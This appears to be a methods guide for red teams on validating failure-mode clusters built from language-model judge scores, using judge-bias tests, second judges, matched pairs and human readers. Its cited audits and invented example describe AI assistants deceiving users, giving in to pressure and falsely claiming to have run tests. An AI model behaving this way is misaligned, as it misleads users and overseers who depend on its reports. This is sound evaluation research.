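Suppose the anchors show that the judge scores long transcripts 0.9 points too high, with a standard error of 0.2, so the true shift is probably between 0.5 and 1.3 points. If the split remains after subtracting 1.3 points from the long transcripts' scores, this bias doesn't explain it, but if subtracting 0.6 points is enough to remove the split, the bias could. The team should let adjusted scores go beyond the ends of the scale, since cutting them off would add a new distortion.

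The team should also shift the scores in a random half of one well-established mode. If even adding three points doesn't split the mode, the clustering method is probably too insensitive for the team to learn much from this test.

A real judge rarely errs by the same amount everywhere, so changing its instructions may give a more realistic shift. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) did this in an audit of GPT-5.5 for deception. The judge rated about 80% of the conversations compliant when told to flag any plausible evidence, and more than 90% of the same conversations compliant when told to flag only direct and unambiguous evidence. The audit did not include clustering. No published experiment seems to vary the bias of a language-model judge and count the failure modes recovered, so each team has to test how much judge bias its own clustering can tolerate.

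### Rescoring with another judge

The same audit shows how much the results can change with the judge. GPT-5.5 held 120 six-turn conversations with a user simulated by Grok 4.3. The judge checked each transcript for six forbidden behaviours, such as fabricating evidence, and four required ones, such as admitting uncertainty when appropriate. A single violation made the transcript non-compliant.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged similar shares of the 120 transcripts compliant (82% and 80%), but they disagreed on 26 transcripts. Of the 36 that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 22 and Opus 24. If they had flagged transcripts independently, they would have had about four in common.

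For clustering, this means more than half of the failures each judge flagged would be missing from the other's dataset. The kinds of failure would also differ, because GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors, while Opus more often flagged mild concessions to a persistent user. A team using one judge might well report a failure mode that a team using the other never saw.

Random variation doesn't explain much of this, at least in the overall rate, which stayed between 81% and 83% over five fresh sets of GPT-5.5 judgements. The use of ten separate criteria doesn't explain much of it either. When Fogliato and colleagues asked for a single overall judgement of deception instead, both judges gave a rate of 84% but still disagreed on 20 transcripts.

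They then tested three systems with three judges, using 120 transcripts per system:

| Judge | Compliant, GPT-5.5 under test | Compliant, Opus 4.7 under test | Compliant, Grok 4.3 under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus each gave their own model the highest rate. That could be favouritism, but the study has no human labels to check this against.

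The criterion that each system violated most often depended more on the judge than on the system. For all three systems, the most common violation was making materially false assertions when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok was the judge. When Opus was the judge, the most common violation differed by system: giving in to pressure for GPT-5.5, fabricating evidence for Opus, and making false assertions for Grok.

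Some of these results rest on very few transcripts. Grok flagged only 11 of the 360, including one from Opus, so its "weakest criterion" for Opus comes from a single conversation. The GPT-5.5 result is better supported, with 125 flagged transcripts, and Opus flagged 68.

The judges disagreed mainly about which transcripts were failures, and much less about the kind of failure. When GPT-5.5 and Opus both flagged a transcript, the criteria they marked overlapped well, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.7. A red team that rescores only the transcripts that passed its first judge's gate will therefore miss most of this disagreement, so it should also rescore a sample of those rejected there.

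The choice of judge sometimes matters less. In a separate audit of how systems infer sensitive personal attributes, Fogliato and colleagues tried changes that included replacing the judge, and none moved the overall rate by more than about six points.

*Audit tools of the trade* gives comparable figures for Petri scores. Its three judges were GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.5:

| Behaviour | Krippendorff's alpha, all three judges | Rank correlation, GLM and Kimi | Rank correlation, GLM and MiniMax | Rank correlation, Kimi and MiniMax |
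|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

GLM and Kimi ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order, and most of the disagreement came from MiniMax. Alpha alone would not have shown this. Without human scores, we can't tell whether MiniMax was less accurate or detected something the others missed.

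These judges' agreement on how realistic the scenarios seemed was close to chance. The researchers attribute this to most realism scores falling in a narrow band, which left little variation for the judges to agree on. Low agreement (alpha) is therefore a reason to look at the scores, but not enough reason to discard a dimension.

MiniMax could not score two transcripts because they were too long. Averaging the available scores would mean using a different set of judges for the longest transcripts, which can itself create a subset shift.

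### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Rescoring is most useful if the second judge makes different mistakes from the first, so one from a different model family seems a sensible choice. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Calling the same model through another provider added almost no independence.

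Judges from different families can disagree often and still share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the 84 verdicts where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong according to human labels, language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

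These were the most confident errors, so they overstate the overlap for ordinary errors. The human raters also disagreed on many of these items, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable judgements. But across all of Jev's errors, the judges gave the same answers as Jev more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, and this held on every set of graded ratings.

Taking a majority vote among judges improves accuracy much less when the judges share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this with a formula that includes the correlation between judges' errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula gives only 82%.

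More judges can also make a result more repeatable without making it much more accurate. On a set of human-rated summaries, Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. A reliability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with expert ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges share an axis of their own is consistent with this. It is important to know if a mode disappears under a second judge, but when it persists, the team has ruled out only the errors that the two judges don't share.

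### Matched pairs

The team can test a cluster using matched pairs from the controlled edits described earlier. The transcripts in each pair differ only in the suspected feature. If that feature is length, the team adds harmless turns to short transcripts from the lower-scoring of two clusters and has the judge rescore them. It then assigns each edited transcript to the nearest existing cluster and counts how many have moved. It should also rescore unedited copies, because some will move by chance.

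The team needs to decide before testing how many changed verdicts would matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on a range of judges. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain. When a judge is very consistent, even a handful of changes is statistically significant, so almost every test would have shown a bias if significance were the only criterion. The study therefore counted a bias only when the change exceeded a set margin. With a margin of 2 per 100, the median 2026 judge was biased in six of the twelve tests, and with a margin of 10, in three.

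The added turns should resemble real conversation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested for length bias by adding a fixed piece of harmless filler. The measured bias was 0.55 for the small judge Qwen3-1.7B but only about 0.13 for MiniMax models. A strong judge may recognise and ignore filler, yet still be influenced by 40 turns of ordinary discussion.

The team can also make the opposite edit, removing the alleged failure, such as a false claim to have run a test, while keeping the length the same. The transcript should then leave its cluster. If transcripts change cluster when their length changes but stay when the failure is removed, the cluster reflects length, not the failure. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses a similar design to test judges of research agents. It starts with runs that reviewers have verified and creates copies that contain one chosen failure. A good judge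 should prefer the original.

Editing finished transcripts tests only the judge. The tested model may actually become more deceptive in long conversations, in which case length triggers a real failure. To find out, the team has to run new short and long conversations and have people score them.

### Having people read the transcripts

People may disagree with a judge about why a model failed even when they agree that it did. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* studies a failure it calls Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of a mathematics problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 2,316 solutions by twelve models in eleven languages. Collapse was the most common failure in every model, according to those labels.

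Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the solutions. Their agreement with Sonnet, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, but only 0.09 on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse.

People applied the category's definition fairly consistently, but Sonnet did not. A second set of native speakers reviewed the solutions, and their kappa with the first set was 0.66 on the 121 solutions for which both sets gave a definite answer. A vague category therefore does not explain why Sonnet differed from the reviewers.

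The prompt was the main cause of the low agreement. Sonnet's instructions had a broader definition of Collapse than the reviewers' did and included a request to look for evidence of every failure type. When Sonnet received the reviewers' instructions instead, its kappa with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same solutions. Both sets of reviewers had seen the same example, so they may have shared a narrow reading of the definition. Still, a red team that finds poor agreement between its judge and one reader should add a second reader and give the judge the same instructions as the readers before deciding whether to drop the failure mode.

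The study also found that half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type. Nearly all of these combined Collapse with Drift, in which a late error spreads through the rest of the solution. The labelling program checked for Collapse first and kept the first type it found. When it checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all possible orders, Collapse accounted for 26% to 76% of failures. Clustering that puts each transcript in one group can hide the same kind of overlap.

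Reading the solutions also uncovered a faulty test. Sonnet labelled Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did, but only 1.17 times as often once the researcher left out two problems about puppies. The Bengali and Chinese translations of both problems had lost the words "with spots". The translated text supported an answer of 11%, but the answer key still had 89%, so models that solved the translated problem correctly counted as failures. Sonnet found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to these problems, while one set of reviewers found it in 4 and the other in 8. A contradictory seed or a broken simulated tool could create a false failure mode in red teaming in the same way, so readers need to see the test as well as the transcript.

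To check a cluster, a team could give two readers 30 transcripts from it and 30 from the closest neighbouring cluster, in random order and without labels. The readers get a short definition of the cluster and one example, then mark whether each transcript fits, with "unclear" as an allowed answer. This is harder than ProbeLLM's intruder test because the transcripts from outside the cluster are always similar to those in it. With 60 transcripts, a kappa of 0.6 between the two readers has a margin of error of about 0.2.

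### Fixing one mode and not the other

If two modes are separate, a fix for one should leave most of the other in place. Developers can test this by changing the model's instructions, tools or training to address the first mode, then rerunning the seeds that produced both. They then do the same with a fix for the second. If each fix reduces only the mode it targets, they have good reason to treat the two as separate problems.

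If one fix removes two failure modes, they may share a mechanism, or the fix may suppress the model's behavior too broadly. For example, a fix that makes the model refuse every request would also stop it from deceiving anyone. The team should therefore also check that the model still completes ordinary tasks.

People should count at least some of the failures themselves. If a fix happens to shorten the model's replies, a judge that scores long transcripts too high for deception will give lower scores after the fix, even if the model deceives users as often as before.

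Yang tests failure modes by adding a suspected condition to problems the model had solved and removing it from problems it had failed. Each condition gets a Shapley value, which averages its effect over all combinations of the other conditions. The largest reported value was 0.37, for calculating areas. Changing the condition gives better evidence than a cluster alone because it shows that the condition affects the result. It doesn't show that the failures share a single mechanism, since a model could get an area wrong through a bad formula, an arithmetic slip or a misread shape.

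### From a suspicious split to a verdict

In an invented example, a team tests a coding assistant and reports two failure modes, "sustained deception" and "isolated false claims", with 120 transcripts each. The team had scored the transcripts on ten dimensions and clustered the scores with a Gaussian mixture that allowed no correlations between dimensions.

The split looks suspicious because the "sustained" transcripts score about 1.3 points higher on every dimension, including those that have nothing to do with deception. They also tend to be longer, with 108 of the 120 having more than 30 turns, compared with 12 of the 120 "isolated" ones. On the anchors, the judge scores long transcripts 1.2 points too high, with a standard error of 0.2.

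- **Resampling:** The same two clusters return in nearly every subsample. This is what either a real split or a steady bias would produce.
- **Null simulation:** The method finds at least two clusters in 190 of 200 single-group datasets, so finding two in the real scores means very little.
- **Known shift:** The clusters become one after the team subtracts only 0.4 points from the long transcripts, far less than the measured bias.
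- **Second judge:** A judge from another family also finds two clusters, and 82% of transcripts fall in matching ones. This looks like support for the split, but each judge's clusters match transcript length 90% of the time. The judges agree with length more than with each other.
- **Matched pairs:** After the team adds ordinary, harmless turns to 40 short "isolated" transcripts, 34 move to the "sustained" cluster. Only 2 of the 40 move when the judge rescores them unedited.
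- **Reading and fix:** Two people read 30 transcripts from each cluster. In 27 of the "sustained" ones and 26 of the "isolated" ones, the assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. Requiring it to attach the test log reduces these claims by a similar proportion in long and short conversations.

The team should report one failure mode, false claims about running tests, and correct the scores for length before making claims about severity. The three quick checks were enough to cast doubt on the split. Comparing the matched pairs revealed the cause, but only the readers could identify the remaining failure mode.

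If the readers had found invented test results in the short conversations and concealed errors in the long ones, there would be two real failure modes, even though the clusters would still have formed because of length. The team would then need a dimension that distinguishes the two modes.

### What a report should disclose

Readers often can't repeat these checks because reports leave out the necessary details. Anand examined 227 papers that used a judge to compare AI systems. About 91% named the judge and 70% gave the number of test items, but only 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

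A report on failure modes should include:

- **The gate:** how many transcripts the team collected, how many it clustered, and the rule for choosing them. The rule matters because, as Fogliato and colleagues point out, flagging a transcript for any single violation adds up the false alarms. With ten criteria and an independent 2% false-alarm rate on each, the judge would flag about 18% of perfectly good transcripts.
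- **The judge:** the model and version, the full prompt and scale, and whether the same model also wrote the descriptions or named the clusters.
- **The measured bias:** the offset on each dimension, compression, halo and any subset shifts, with their uncertainty and the number of anchors.
- **The clustering:** the method and settings, the alternatives the team tried, and the share of transcripts left as noise.
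- **Overlap:** how many transcripts fit more than one mode, and how the team chose between them.
- **The checks:** the result of each one, including any that the mode failed, and which ones the team skipped.
- **Each mode:** its definition, the number of transcripts, the agreement between human readers, and examples from both the centre and the edge of the cluster.
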